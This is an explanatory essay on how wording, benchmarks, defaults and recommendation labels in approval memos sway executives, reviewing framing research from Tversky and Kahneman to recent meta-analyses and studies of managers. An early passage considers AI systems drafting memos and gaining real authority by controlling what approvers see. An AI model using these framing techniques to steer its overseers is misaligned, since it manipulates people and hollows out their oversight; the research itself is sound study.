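# Framing, defaults and recommended options in executive approval

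## The approval memo and the ways its wording can sway a decision

An approval memo sets out one or more options and asks an executive or a board to approve one of them. Companies use such memos for acquisitions, budgets, new products and plant closures. The drafter may have spent weeks on the analysis, while the approver, who may be one executive, a committee or a whole board, may have only an hour to consider it. Much of the long-running research in psychology and economics on how the presentation of a choice changes what people choose is relevant to these memos. Given the same facts, an approver may accept or reject a proposal depending on whether the drafter writes of jobs saved or jobs lost, what the figures are compared with, what happens if nobody decides, and which option is labelled "recommended". It is less settled how large these effects are and which of them hold for experienced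 decision-makers.

### Why the approver depends on the drafter

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model a principal (the approver) and an agent (the drafter) face several projects that look identical at first. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal cannot tell a good project from a ruinous one, so she accepts whatever the agent proposes, and she is right to do so as long as their interests overlap somewhat. Her expected payoff is

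*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of informing herself,

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favourite.

The middle term covers the cases in which the drafter in effect decides. In an illustrative case, the approver understands the file one time in five and the drafter nine times in ten. The drafter's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the approver had the right to overrule it each time. The figure rises when the approver is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

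Boards are a clear case of this dependence. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) and Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum write that directors meet periodically, serve part-time and rely heavily on information others present to them. They expect AI to narrow the information gap by letting directors analyse and question more. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells board software, so that forecast deserves some caution.

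AI can also write the papers that directors read. Nobody seems to have counted how many approval memos AI systems already draft, and the figures on boards' use of AI are mixed. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026), a law firm's commentary, cites a Nasdaq survey of May 2026 in which 10% of respondents used AI in board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no such plans. Only 8% said their board had an approved tool. By some accounts, though, about two-thirds of board members use AI in their role as directors. Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026) also reports boards using AI to summarise papers and challenge management, often without a formal policy.

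For most boards, a company in which an AI system writes most memos and people keep the power to sign is therefore still a projection. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the approvers in such a company would keep formal authority, but real authority would move to the system unless they informed themselves in some other way. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, notes that in science, too, an actor that controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right of approval. The framework counts human approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the proposal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, adds competence and time to these conditions, few of which an approver with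 an hour and a short memo would meet.

### One memo, six versions

Bazerman (1983), in *The Relevance of Kahneman and Tversky's Concept of Framing to Organization Behavior*, devised a problem that has since become a standard one in management research. A car manufacturer is in difficulty, and three plants and 6,000 jobs are at risk. The vice-president of production has two plans. A memo to the executive committee might put them like this:

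> Plan A saves one plant and 2,000 jobs for certain. Plan B has a one-third chance of saving everything and a two-thirds chance of saving nothing.

On average each plan keeps 2,000 jobs, since a third of 6,000 is 2,000. The plans differ only in risk. Suppose the committee also already knows that the company's target for the restructuring is to keep 3,000 jobs and that its closest rival kept 1,000 in a similar closure. The drafter can now write five more versions without changing any fact about either plan.

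| Version | What the drafter writes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss wording | "Plan A costs two plants and 4,000 jobs for certain. Plan B has a one-third chance of costing nothing and a two-thirds chance of costing everything." | The description of the outcomes |
| Different benchmark | "Plan A saves 2,000 jobs, 1,000 short of our target" in place of "1,000 more than our closest rival" | The level against which the reader measures the outcomes |
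| Threat label | A subject line that begins "Threat to our manufacturing base" in place of "Opportunity to renew our manufacturing base" | The category in which the reader places the whole issue |
| Default clause | "If the committee takes no decision by Friday, management will carry out Plan A." | The result of doing nothing |
| Recommendation label | "Plan A (recommended)" | What the reader knows about the drafter's preference |

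Gain-loss framing means describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Bazerman reports that more than 80% of people choose Plan A over a gamble when they read of plants and jobs saved, but more than 80% choose the gamble when they read of plants and jobs lost. He explains this with prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to this theory, people compare each outcome with a reference point and count anything above it as a gain and anything below it as a loss. They usually play safe when choosing between gains but gamble when choosing between losses. People who read "saves" compare the outcome with total closure and see every surviving job as a gain, whereas those who read "costs" compare it with today's workforce and see every lost job as a loss.

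Memos also contain a simpler kind of frame, which describes a single attribute in either good or bad terms. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, gives the example of ground beef that can be described as 80% lean or 20% fat. Researchers call this attribute framing, and the plant-closure kind risky-choice framing, because one of its options is safe and the other is a gamble.

A benchmark also moves the reference point, but through a number or an expectation rather than a choice of words. In the table, Plan A "saves 2,000 jobs" under both benchmarks, and only the comparison differs. Experiments on animals isolate this mechanism because animals don't read wording. In one described by Kühberger, Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) accustomed some starlings to one food pellet per trial and others to seven. Both groups then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of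 two or six. Every outcome was a gain for the first group and a loss for the second. In this and similar studies, the animals' choices depended on the reference point much as human choices do. Dunegan (1989), in *Framing the Problem and Making Decisions*, found that experienced engineers, scientists and managers made different research funding decisions after subtle cues that apparently shifted their reference point without changing the facts.

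The threat label classifies the situation before the committee reads either plan. It does not describe an outcome or provide a standard of comparison.

A default is the option that takes effect if the approver does not choose another, and a drafter can set one without expressing an opinion. A recommendation expresses an opinion but does not change what happens if the approver does not respond. Organisations can turn a recommendation into a default. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that use an AI system's recommendations. In the first, staff may question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the second, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees who disagree must justify overriding them.

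### Description invariance

Gain-loss framing violates description invariance, the principle that a choice should not change when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, add that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the decision-maker would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem, even when no such reflection takes place. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, offer a practical test in which two versions that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together should produce the same preference when they see them separately.

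The plant-closure problem is modelled on one about a disease that threatens 600 lives, and people's answers to that problem fail the test badly. Of 152 people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the programme with the certain result; of 155 who read about deaths, 22% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people don't convert options to a standard form, as the visual system does when a white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and circular. Readers accept "2,000 saved" as written and don't turn it into "4,000 lost". The wording would also stop mattering if people judged plans only by their average outcomes, but hardly anyone does.

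Only some of the versions in the table violate the principle. An approver who picks Plan A under "saves" and Plan B under "costs" cannot justify the switch when the two memos are compared. The same holds for the threat label, and for the benchmark if the committee already knew both figures. A target it had never heard of would be new information and could be a reason to choose differently. An approver who responds to the default clause or the recommendation can point to a real difference from the original memo, either in what will happen on Friday or in what the drafter thinks. Following a well-informed drafter may be sensible, as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal does. Whether a recommendation has too much influence therefore depends on how good the drafter's judgment is and whose interests it serves.

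### Neither lying nor leaving things out

A lie puts a false statement into the memo, for instance that Plan A saves 3,000 jobs. An omission leaves out something that bears on the choice, such as the two-thirds chance that Plan B saves nothing, or a Plan C that the analysts worked out but the drafter dislikes. Aghion and Tirole's model includes omission, since whoever lacks formal authority chooses which of his findings to pass on. A colleague with the analysis file could catch both faults by checking each figure and looking for what is missing, but would find neither fault in any of the six versions of the plant memo.

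Gain wording becomes an omission if the drafter deletes the total. "Saves 2,000 jobs" doesn't mention the other 4,000, and the reader can work out that number only because the memo also gives the total of 6,000. Kühberger points out that the total in the disease problem likewise ensures that the two wordings match.

### How researchers measure the effect

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each participant one version and compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant answers both versions, and researchers count how many change their answer.

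Enslin, Hall and du Toit (2022), in *The susceptibility of management accountants to framing bias*, gave 219 practising management accountants both wordings of the plant-closure problem, in random order and never one directly after the other. Under the gain wording, 64.4% chose the certain plan, compared with 52.5% under the loss wording.

A between-subjects test is closer to an approver's situation, since a committee normally sees one memo. Participants who see both versions may notice that they are equivalent and answer consistently, which would shrink the effect, although Kahneman and Tversky report that it survives when the same people answer both within a few minutes. But a within-subjects test can detect individual changes that cancel out across a group, as another of the accountants' questions shows. It asked whether they would pay again for a staff event after losing the same sum,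 either on the event itself or through an unrelated bankruptcy. About 69% to 70% chose the same option under each wording, so a comparison of groups would have found no effect. Yet 34.2% of the individuals changed their answer, roughly half in each direction. Some of them might have done so even if asked an identical question twice, so the wording may not explain all of the changes.

To compare studies, researchers convert results into an effect size. The usual one is *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

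*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If approvers rate Plan A at 60 out of 100 on average under one wording and 50 under another, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size *d* is 0.5. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Choices between two plans have no average rating, so researchers first compute the odds of choosing the certain plan under each wording. One standard conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio of those odds by 0.55. This gives a *d* of about 1.2 for the disease problem and about 0.3 for the accountants' answers to the plant problem, if the accountants' two sets of answers are treated as separate groups.

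### Who stands in for the executives

Senior executives rarely appear in these experiments because there are few of them, their time is expensive, and real approval memos are confidential. A company also cannot make the same plant-closure decision twice under different wordings to compare how its board responds. Even questionnaires can draw few responses. When a professional institute sent Enslin and colleagues' survey to its members, 2.48% responded, and the researchers could not rule out that people who answered the gain-loss questions differed from those who did not.

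Researchers therefore study people who resemble executives in some respect. Students are available in large numbers and suit a first test of whether an effect exists. Managers decide on proposals at work, though usually smaller ones. Traders risk real money and soon learn the result, so they are useful for testing whether practice reduces an effect. Legislators may follow the most similar procedure, because they hold formal authority and vote on texts that others have often drafted, but they answer to voters and parties rather than a board.

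The choice of participants can change the result of a framing study, as in Boudreau (1991), *The Effect of Framing on Layoff Decisions*, a working paper without formal review. He noted that earlier layoff studies had relied on business students, and gave a version of the problem involving 600 jobs to both undergraduates and personnel executives. Each participant saw one wording. Among the students, 65 of 94 chose the certain option under the gain wording and 38 of 97 under the loss wording. Among the executives, 20 of 38 chose it under each wording. Several executives explained that knowing the number of job losses lets a company plan, help the people who leave and tell staff the truth, none of which the problem mentions.

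With only 38 people per wording, the study is too small to show that the executives were immune to framing. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on their difference is about 22 percentage points either way, so the result rules out an effect as large as the students' 30 points but not one of 15 or 20. These executives also worked three to seven levels below the chief executive, and layoffs were their own field.

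Other professionals have shown no such resistance. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share favouring radiation was 18% when the statistics were given as survival rates and 44% when they were given as death rates. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. A result from students may therefore overstate the effect of wording on a board or may be about right, and knowing that the sample was students is not enough to tell which.

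## Gain and loss wording in managers' risky choices

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, published in 1981, 72% of participants chose the certain programme when the outcomes were worded as gains and 22% chose it when they were worded as losses, a gap of 50 percentage points. Most later experiments have found a gap about half as wide, and few of them involved managers.

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth's 1998 typology adds goal framing to risky-choice and attribute framing. Goal framing presents either the benefit of acting or the harm of failing to act. For example, a drafter might replace "Closing one plant now will protect our credit rating" with "Unless we close one plant now, our credit rating will suffer."

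That rewrite would probably achieve little. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the effect of goal framing on a message's persuasiveness at about *d* = 0.1. Attribute framing seems to change opinions more than plans. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.82 on attitudes but only 0.05 on intentions. If executives reacted as these consumers did, describing a project as having "a 70% chance of success" rather than "a 30% chance of failure" would improve its ratings but win few extra approvals. In risky-choice experiments, by contrast, framing changes the choice itself.

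### The plant memo in prospect theory

Prospect theory explains the shift by the shape of its value curve. Each further job saved or lost matters slightly less than the one before. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has the value −*λx*^0.88. The exponent bends the curve, and the factor *λ*, which they estimated at 2.25, represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the preference in the plant problem reverses even without them.

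| Wording | Plan A (certain) | Plan B (gamble) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs saved | 2,000^0.88 ≈ 803 | ⅓ × 6,000^0.88 ≈ 704 | 0.88 |
| Jobs lost | −*λ* × 4,000^0.88 ≈ −1,479*λ* | −*λ* × ⅔ × 6,000^0.88 ≈ −1,408*λ* | 0.95 |

Under the gain wording, saving 6,000 jobs is worth less than three times as much as saving 2,000. A one-third chance of saving 6,000 is therefore worth only about 0.88 times as much as saving 2,000 for certain, so Plan A is the better option. (The ratio matches the exponent only by coincidence.) Under the loss wording, losing 6,000 jobs hurts less than one and a half times as much as losing 4,000. A two-thirds chance of losing 6,000 is therefore only about 0.95 times as bad as losing 4,000 for certain, so Plan B is the better option.

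Loss aversion does not explain this reversal, although writers often say it does, because *λ* multiplies both plans in the lower row and cancels out. The gamble would still be preferred by the same ratio if losses weighed no more than gains. Loss aversion affects a choice when an option mixes gains with losses, such as a product launch that could make or lose money.

According to the formula, the wording reverses the choice only if Plan A saves between about 1,720 and 2,215 jobs. Under the gain wording, the gamble is worth as much as saving about 1,720 jobs for certain. Under the loss wording, it is as bad as losing about 3,785 jobs for certain, which would leave 2,215.

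Real choices also fall outside this narrow band. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with Chinese online participants, including one in which the certain option was better on average. It protected the health of 10 out of 32 sick children, while the gamble offered a 25% chance of protecting all 32, or 8 on average. By the formula above, people should choose the certain option under both wordings. Yet 70% of participants chose the gamble under the loss wording, compared with 44% under the gain wording. Decision weights can explain this, because in prospect theory people treat a 75% chance of disaster as if it were lower. A drafter who uses loss wording can therefore draw people towards a gamble that is worse on average.

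### How large the effect is

Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. It covered a wide range of tasks and did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null results. Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018 with such a correction. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, but theirs was higher, at 0.52, so selective publication does not seem to have inflated the effect.

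Two large data collections point to a similar or slightly higher figure for the disease problem itself. The Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same experiments and reported every result, found an effect of 0.60. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of about 0.61 on a closely related measure among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. An effect of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points between the two wordings.

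These figures might still depend on details of the problem, such as the number of lives at stake or the one-third probability. DeKay and colleagues tested this in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022) with a new design, the metastudy, which consists of many tiny studies, each with a different combination of features from a large set. Their first metastudy varied the domain (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amount at risk, the probability, the order of the options and the layout. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted under almost all of these changes. The most surprising result across three metastudies with 2,338 participants was that the effect became up to twice as large when the researchers replaced the certain option with a slightly risky one. Prospect theory predicts that the effect should shrink.

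This last result applies more closely to approval memos, where a "certain" plan is seldom certain. Closing two plants might eliminate more jobs than planned if suppliers fail or a union strikes. *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options* notes that sure things and all-or-nothing gambles both seem rare in life generally, yet little framing research has used risks in between. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports that the effect is smaller near 1% or 99% than at moderate probabilities. Rewording a memo should therefore affect the decision less when the memo concerns a remote catastrophe than when it concerns a project with even odds.

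### The missing half of the certain option

The memo describes both the good and the bad outcome of Plan B, but only one of the two for Plan A. Several researchers suspect that this imbalance, rather than the contrast between gains and losses, produces much of the effect.

The psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the certain option is better than the gamble in the first case and worse in the second, so switching between them would be sensible. Mandel added the word "exactly" to rule out this reading. Without the word, 58% chose the certain option under the gain wording and 26% under the loss wording. With it, the shares were 59% and 43%, but each group had only about 38 people, so chance could explain the narrower gap. Joseph Simmons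 and Leif Nelson reran the test with about 98 people per group and reported on the research blog Data Colada that a strong framing effect remained with "exactly". A colleague of theirs had used the same word with 250 students over two years, and 63% chose the certain option under the gain wording and 25% under the loss wording. Mandel disputed the replication in a long reply, but the larger samples support Simmons and Nelson.

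Omitting part of the gamble's description has a much stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kühberger and Tanner (2010) with 1,119 participants, who chose between a sure option and a gamble in four environmental problems. Some participants read both outcomes of the gamble and others read only one. The table shows the three versions as they would appear in the plant memo, with the share of participants who chose the gamble in each.

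| Description of Plan B | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 44% | 65% |
| "A one-third chance of saving everything" or "a two-thirds chance of costing everything" | 57% | 54% |
| "A two-thirds chance of saving nothing" or "a one-third chance of costing nothing" | 31% | 76% |

The framing effect disappeared in the middle row and more than doubled in the last. Prospect theory cannot explain the middle row, because it gives an outcome of zero no value, so mentioning that outcome should make no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, fits better because it holds that people reduce numbers to their gist. When the memo states both outcomes of the gamble, the gain version becomes a choice between "some jobs saved" and "some or no jobs saved", so the certain plan looks safer. The loss version becomes a choice between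 "some jobs lost" and "some or no jobs lost", so the gamble looks better. If the memo omits the zero outcome, both plans become "some saved" in the gain version and "some lost" in the loss version, and the gist no longer gives people a reason to prefer either plan.

A complete description of both options should therefore remove the effect, and in earlier experiments it usually did. Most of those experiments had fewer than 100 participants for this comparison. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that an effect about half the usual size remained, but it too had only 97 participants who read complete descriptions. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, recruited to resemble the US population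 in most respects other than education. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all in either the gain or the loss wording.

With the standard descriptions, 23.8% chose the gamble under the gain wording and 47.5% under the loss wording. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. By the conversion used earlier for the accountants, *d* fell from about 0.59 to about 0.26. An approver who reads "Plan A keeps 2,000 jobs and cuts 4,000" should therefore be influenced less by the wording than one who reads only half of that description, though the wording should still have some effect.

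DeKay attributes the remaining framing effect to negations sounding milder than absolutes. He scores the description of an option as +1 if it contains only good news, −1 if it contains only bad news and 0 if it contains both. The standard gain wording then compares a certain option at +1 with a gamble at 0, and the standard loss wording compares a certain option at −1 with a gamble at 0. Complete descriptions should all score 0, which would leave no framing effect. But "400 people will not be saved" may strike readers as less bad than "no people will be saved". When DeKay allowed for this, a complete description of the certain option scored +0.39 under the gain wording and −0.39 under the loss wording, enough to account for the remaining effect. He added this version of the model after planning the study, so it needs a test on new data, although it also fitted the two samples from 2024.

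### What the wording tells the reader about the drafter

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that the two wordings often convey different information, contrary to what all these explanations assume. Speakers tend to describe a thing by whichever property is higher than they expected, so someone who calls a glass "half full" has usually seen it emptier. A committee that reads "saves 2,000 jobs" may likewise infer that the drafter had feared worse, or that the drafter favours Plan A. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for cases where a choice of wording reveals something that neither wording states.

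On this account, an approver can reasonably react to the frame. The two memos give the same facts about the plants, but their wording reveals different things about the judgment of the drafter, who has spent weeks on the file. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal similarly relies on the drafter's judgment when she accepts his proposal, but here the drafter has not openly made one.

The inference is reliable only to the extent that the drafter's words reflect the drafter's honest view. If the company's template always asks for "jobs saved", the approver learns nothing about this closure from the phrase and is mistaken to react to it. If the drafter chooses words that favor Plan A for private reasons, the approver detects a real preference, but it is not a trustworthy guide to the better plan. Experiments resemble the template case because the researcher assigns the wording at random. Participants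 do not know this, so a habit that works well in ordinary conversation could mislead them in the laboratory.

Information leakage explains attribute framing well. It explains Zhou and colleagues' results less well, because the effect vanished or doubled depending on how the gamble was described, even though the gain wording of the certain option stayed the same. Leakage should also fade when the same person reads both wordings, since an author who uses both gives no hint of a preference. Still, Dorison and Heller (2022) found that observers trust decision-makers more, and regard them as better leaders, when their choices respond to gain and loss wording. An executive who is unaffected by the wording may therefore seem cold to colleagues.

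### Senior managers and a dilemma from their own firm

Managers might resist the influence of gain or loss wording because they know the business, or because they bring their own reference point, such as a performance target, which a memo's wording cannot easily displace. Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Breaking the frame*. In their second study, senior managers from one organisation read a scenario that closely mirrored a strategic dilemma the organisation was facing at the time.

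The researchers also tested a remedy called causal cognitive mapping, in which participants write down the factors they consider relevant and draw arrows from causes to effects. In a first study, final-year management students read a strategic case in either positive or negative wording. Half drew their map before choosing and half afterwards. The wording influenced the students who chose first, but not those who mapped first. In the study of senior managers, the wording likewise affected those who went straight from the text to the decision, as an approver with an hour to spare might do, but not those who mapped first.

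Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to ‘think harder’*, rejected both conclusions. In their experiments, an instruction to think harder removed the effect among undergraduates without any mapping, and respondents with managerial experience did not show the effect even without the instruction. They also objected to the task because experienced respondents wanted to avoid risk or devise new strategies, and an experiment with two fixed options cannot properly record either wish. Real committees have the same wish, and an executive who dislikes both plans for the car plants can send the memo back and ask for a third.

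Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues replied in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making* (2002), where they reanalysed Wright and Goodwin's data and defended their original claims. They argued that their scenarios had been realistic enough. The supposedly simpler alternative was a decision-tree exercise, which they concluded had confused people and failed to remove the bias. The two teams drew opposite conclusions from partly the same data, and their exchange did not settle whether experienced managers react to the wording. Hodgkinson and colleagues' second study is still valuable because it combined senior people with a live problem, but it tested only one organisation and needs support from studies elsewhere.

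### Norwegian advisers and leaders

*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) used much larger samples. It reports four preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance) on 1,337 people in Norway. Mayiwar mainly tested whether people take different risks for others than for themselves, and he found no consistent difference. Each participant also answered in both the gain and loss wordings, in random order, on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the safe option) to 9 (strong preference for the risky one), with 5 meaning no preference. In the first three experiments, he adapted the problem to the participants' work.

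| Participants | Number | Subject of the choice | Average, gain wording | Average, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | 271 | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| Mostly leaders in a municipality | 237 | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Mostly leaders at a hospital | 239 | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Employees and leaders from various organisations | 590 | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

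The loss wording raised the preference for risk every time, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. All eight averages stayed below 5, so each group leaned towards the safe option whatever the wording. These professionals became only slightly less cautious, whereas the majority preference in Tversky and Kahneman's study switched from the safe option to the risky one. A shift of 0.3 to 0.4 points would seldom overturn a clear preference, though it might decide a close vote.

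In all four experiments, the shift was statistically significant by conventional tests, but the Bayes factors were inconclusive. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit a world with and without an effect. Mayiwar reports factors of 0.43, 0.68, 0.72 and 1.74 in favour of a framing effect. By the usual convention, anything between a third and 3 is weak evidence.

The significance tests and the Bayes factors should not disagree so sharply, especially in the fourth experiment, where the result was highly significant. They probably disagree because the Bayes factors treat each person's two answers as if they came from two different people. A rough calculation on that assumption closely reproduces all four Bayes factors. Pairing each person's answers instead gives factors of about 0.9, 4, 9 and more than 10,000. The evidence for some effect is then moderate among the municipal and hospital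 leaders, very strong in the mixed sample, and inconclusive only among the financial advisers.

The shift was only about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, roughly a quarter to a third of the usual figure for the disease problem. The within-subjects design, which encourages consistent answers, may explain part of the difference. The correlations between the two answers, which ranged from 0.36 among the financial advisers to 0.74 in the mixed sample, are compatible with this, although people with stable tastes for risk would also answer both versions similarly. Mayiwar found that controlling for the order of the wordings made no difference to the results, but this does not show how participants would have answered if they had seen only one version, as an approver does.

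The effect can persist when people make repeated choices. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, participants made a series of such choices and took the gamble 40% of the time under the gain wording and 60% under the loss wording. Enslin and colleagues' management accountants, who also saw both versions of the plant problem, shifted by 12 points. Leadership experience does not seem to explain why Mayiwar's effect was small. In his fourth experiment, most participants held no leadership role and the problem was unrelated to their work, but the shift was as small as among the hospital leaders.

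The choices were also hypothetical, and the Usher Institute's *Seeing What Matters* acknowledges that attempts to apply framing in the field often have muted or very mixed results. Even the layoff problems differed from an approval memo, because Mayiwar's participants decided for themselves or for a single colleague, whereas the committee choosing between Plan A and Plan B decides for 6,000 employees and has to answer for the result.

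## Performance targets as the line between gain and loss

People who read the disease problem have no standard of their own for a good outcome, so the wording can supply one. Executives usually have several, such as the budget, last year's result and a rough sense of how rivals are doing, and whoever drafts a memo decides which of these to show beside a forecast.

Suppose a division can either keep its present products, which will earn €46 million next year for certain, or replace one of them, which gives it an even chance of earning €50 million or €42 million. Both plans have expected earnings of €46 million. The division's budget sets an earnings target of €50 million. It earned €42 million last year, and its closest rival earned €46 million.

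| Benchmark in the memo | Keep present products | Replace one | Better option in prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (€50 million) | €4 million below | On budget or €8 million below | Replace one |
| Last year (€42 million) | €4 million above | €8 million above or level | Keep present products |
| Closest rival (€46 million) | Level | €4 million above or €4 million below | Keep present products |

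The last column uses the value formula from the plant problem, again without decision weights. Measured against the budget, a 50% chance of falling €8 million short is about 0.92 times as bad as falling €4 million short for certain, so the gamble is the better option. Against last year, the same ratio favours the safe plan, because a 50% chance of gaining €8 million is worth less than a certain €4 million. Against the rival, the gamble offers a gain or an equal loss, so loss aversion makes it less attractive. A drafter who wants the replacement approved would therefore quote the budget as the target.

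All of this assumes that managers who are below a target take more risks, and that approvers judge plans against whichever figure the memo gives. There is better evidence for the first assumption than for the second.

### How aspiration levels form

In organisational research, an aspiration level is the performance that a firm or manager treats as satisfactory. Herbert Simon suggested that people simplify a choice by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and Richard Cyert and James March built this idea into their behavioural theory of the firm in 1963. They argued that managers look for ways to improve and accept more risk when their firm falls short of its aspiration level, and have less reason to change anything when the firm exceeds that level.

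A historical aspiration level comes from the firm's own past results, and a social one from the results of comparable firms. An explicit target, such as a budget or a required rate of return, is set by someone in the company. It stays the same until someone revises it, whereas a historical level changes with each new result.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, calculated the historical level for Japanese shipbuilders as a weighted average of the last aspiration level and the last result:

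*A*ₜ = *aA*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *a*)*P*ₜ₋₁

Here *A* is the aspiration level, *P* is performance, *t* is the year, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old aspiration level. When *a* is low, managers adjust their aspiration level quickly. The table shows an invented firm over three years, starting from an aspiration level of 8% return on assets.

| Year | Aspiration level, *a* = 0.3 | Aspiration level, *a* = 0.8 | Result |
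|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

With *a* = 0.3, the level for the second year is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4%. In the third year, managers who adjust quickly have got used to the bad second year and regard 7.5% as a success, while those who adjust slowly still regard it as a shortfall.

Audia and Greve tried different values of *a* and kept those that best fitted the shipbuilders' behaviour: 0.1 for return on equity, 0.2 for return on sales and 0.3 for return on assets. Last year's result therefore made up 70% to 90% of this year's standard. They estimated these weights from what the firms did, not from asking managers what would have satisfied them.

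### Managers' choices below the line

Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, tested 237 managers, from junior to very senior, at 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands. Of these, 224 gave usable answers. A computer first offered each manager a choice between a certain loss and an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing. It then varied the odds until the manager had no preference between the two.

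The answers give a value for *α* in a formula by the mathematician Peter Fishburn. The formula defines an option's risk as the sum of (*t* − *x*)^*α* over all results *x* below the target *t*, with each term weighted by its probability. Managers with *α* below 1 care mainly about whether they reach the target and will gamble to do so. Managers with *α* above 1 mind large shortfalls much more than small ones and avoid such gambles. For example, a manager with a target of $0 might be indifferent between losing $10 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing $20 and a 20% chance of gaining $30. That manager's *α* is log(1/0.8) / log 2, or about 0.32.

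On average across the questions, 158 of the 224 managers (71%) had an *α* below 1. The share was lowest, at 55%, among 75 European managers who decided on behalf of their company with millions of dollars at stake. About half of them were vice-presidents or above, so this group most closely matches the people who approve large projects.

The researchers gave the same 75 managers another problem, in which a loss of $20 million was likely to cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. This time 48 of them (64%) avoided risk. Laughhunn and colleagues write in their abstract that 64% "switched" to risk aversion, but 34 of the 75 had avoided risk before anyone mentioned ruin. The paper's other figures imply that the danger of ruin made 21 managers (28%) switch from seeking risk to avoiding it, while 7 switched the other way. Senior managers gave more weight to large shortfalls than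 junior managers did, and the difference was wider when ruin was possible.

The money was hypothetical, and the "target" was a return of zero. The managers who decided for their company knew in advance that the researchers would judge them against that target. The experiment therefore shows how managers choose between losses. Applying that result to a division that makes a profit but misses its budget requires a further inference.

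*Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (Payne, Laughhunn and Crum, 1980), a second study by the same team, came closer to that situation. It moved all the outcomes of two gambles up or down by the same amount. Suppose Project I has equal chances of gaining $5 million, breaking even and losing $5 million, and Project II has equal chances of gaining $2 million, breaking even and losing $2 million. If every outcome rises by $3 million, Project II can no longer lose money but Project I still can. If every outcome falls by $3 million, Project II always loses money and only Project I can make a profit.

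With gambles of this sort, 84 managers at European firms chose the equivalent of Project I 35% of the time after the upward shift and 66% after the downward shift. Among 30 students, the figures were 23% and 67%. The students' choices hardly changed when the shift was too small to place one gamble wholly above or below zero. In another experiment, with 42 students, the preference also reversed when the gamble that offered a chance of profit had the narrower spread of outcomes. People were attracted by the chance of reaching the line, and they took on more variation only when they needed it to get there.

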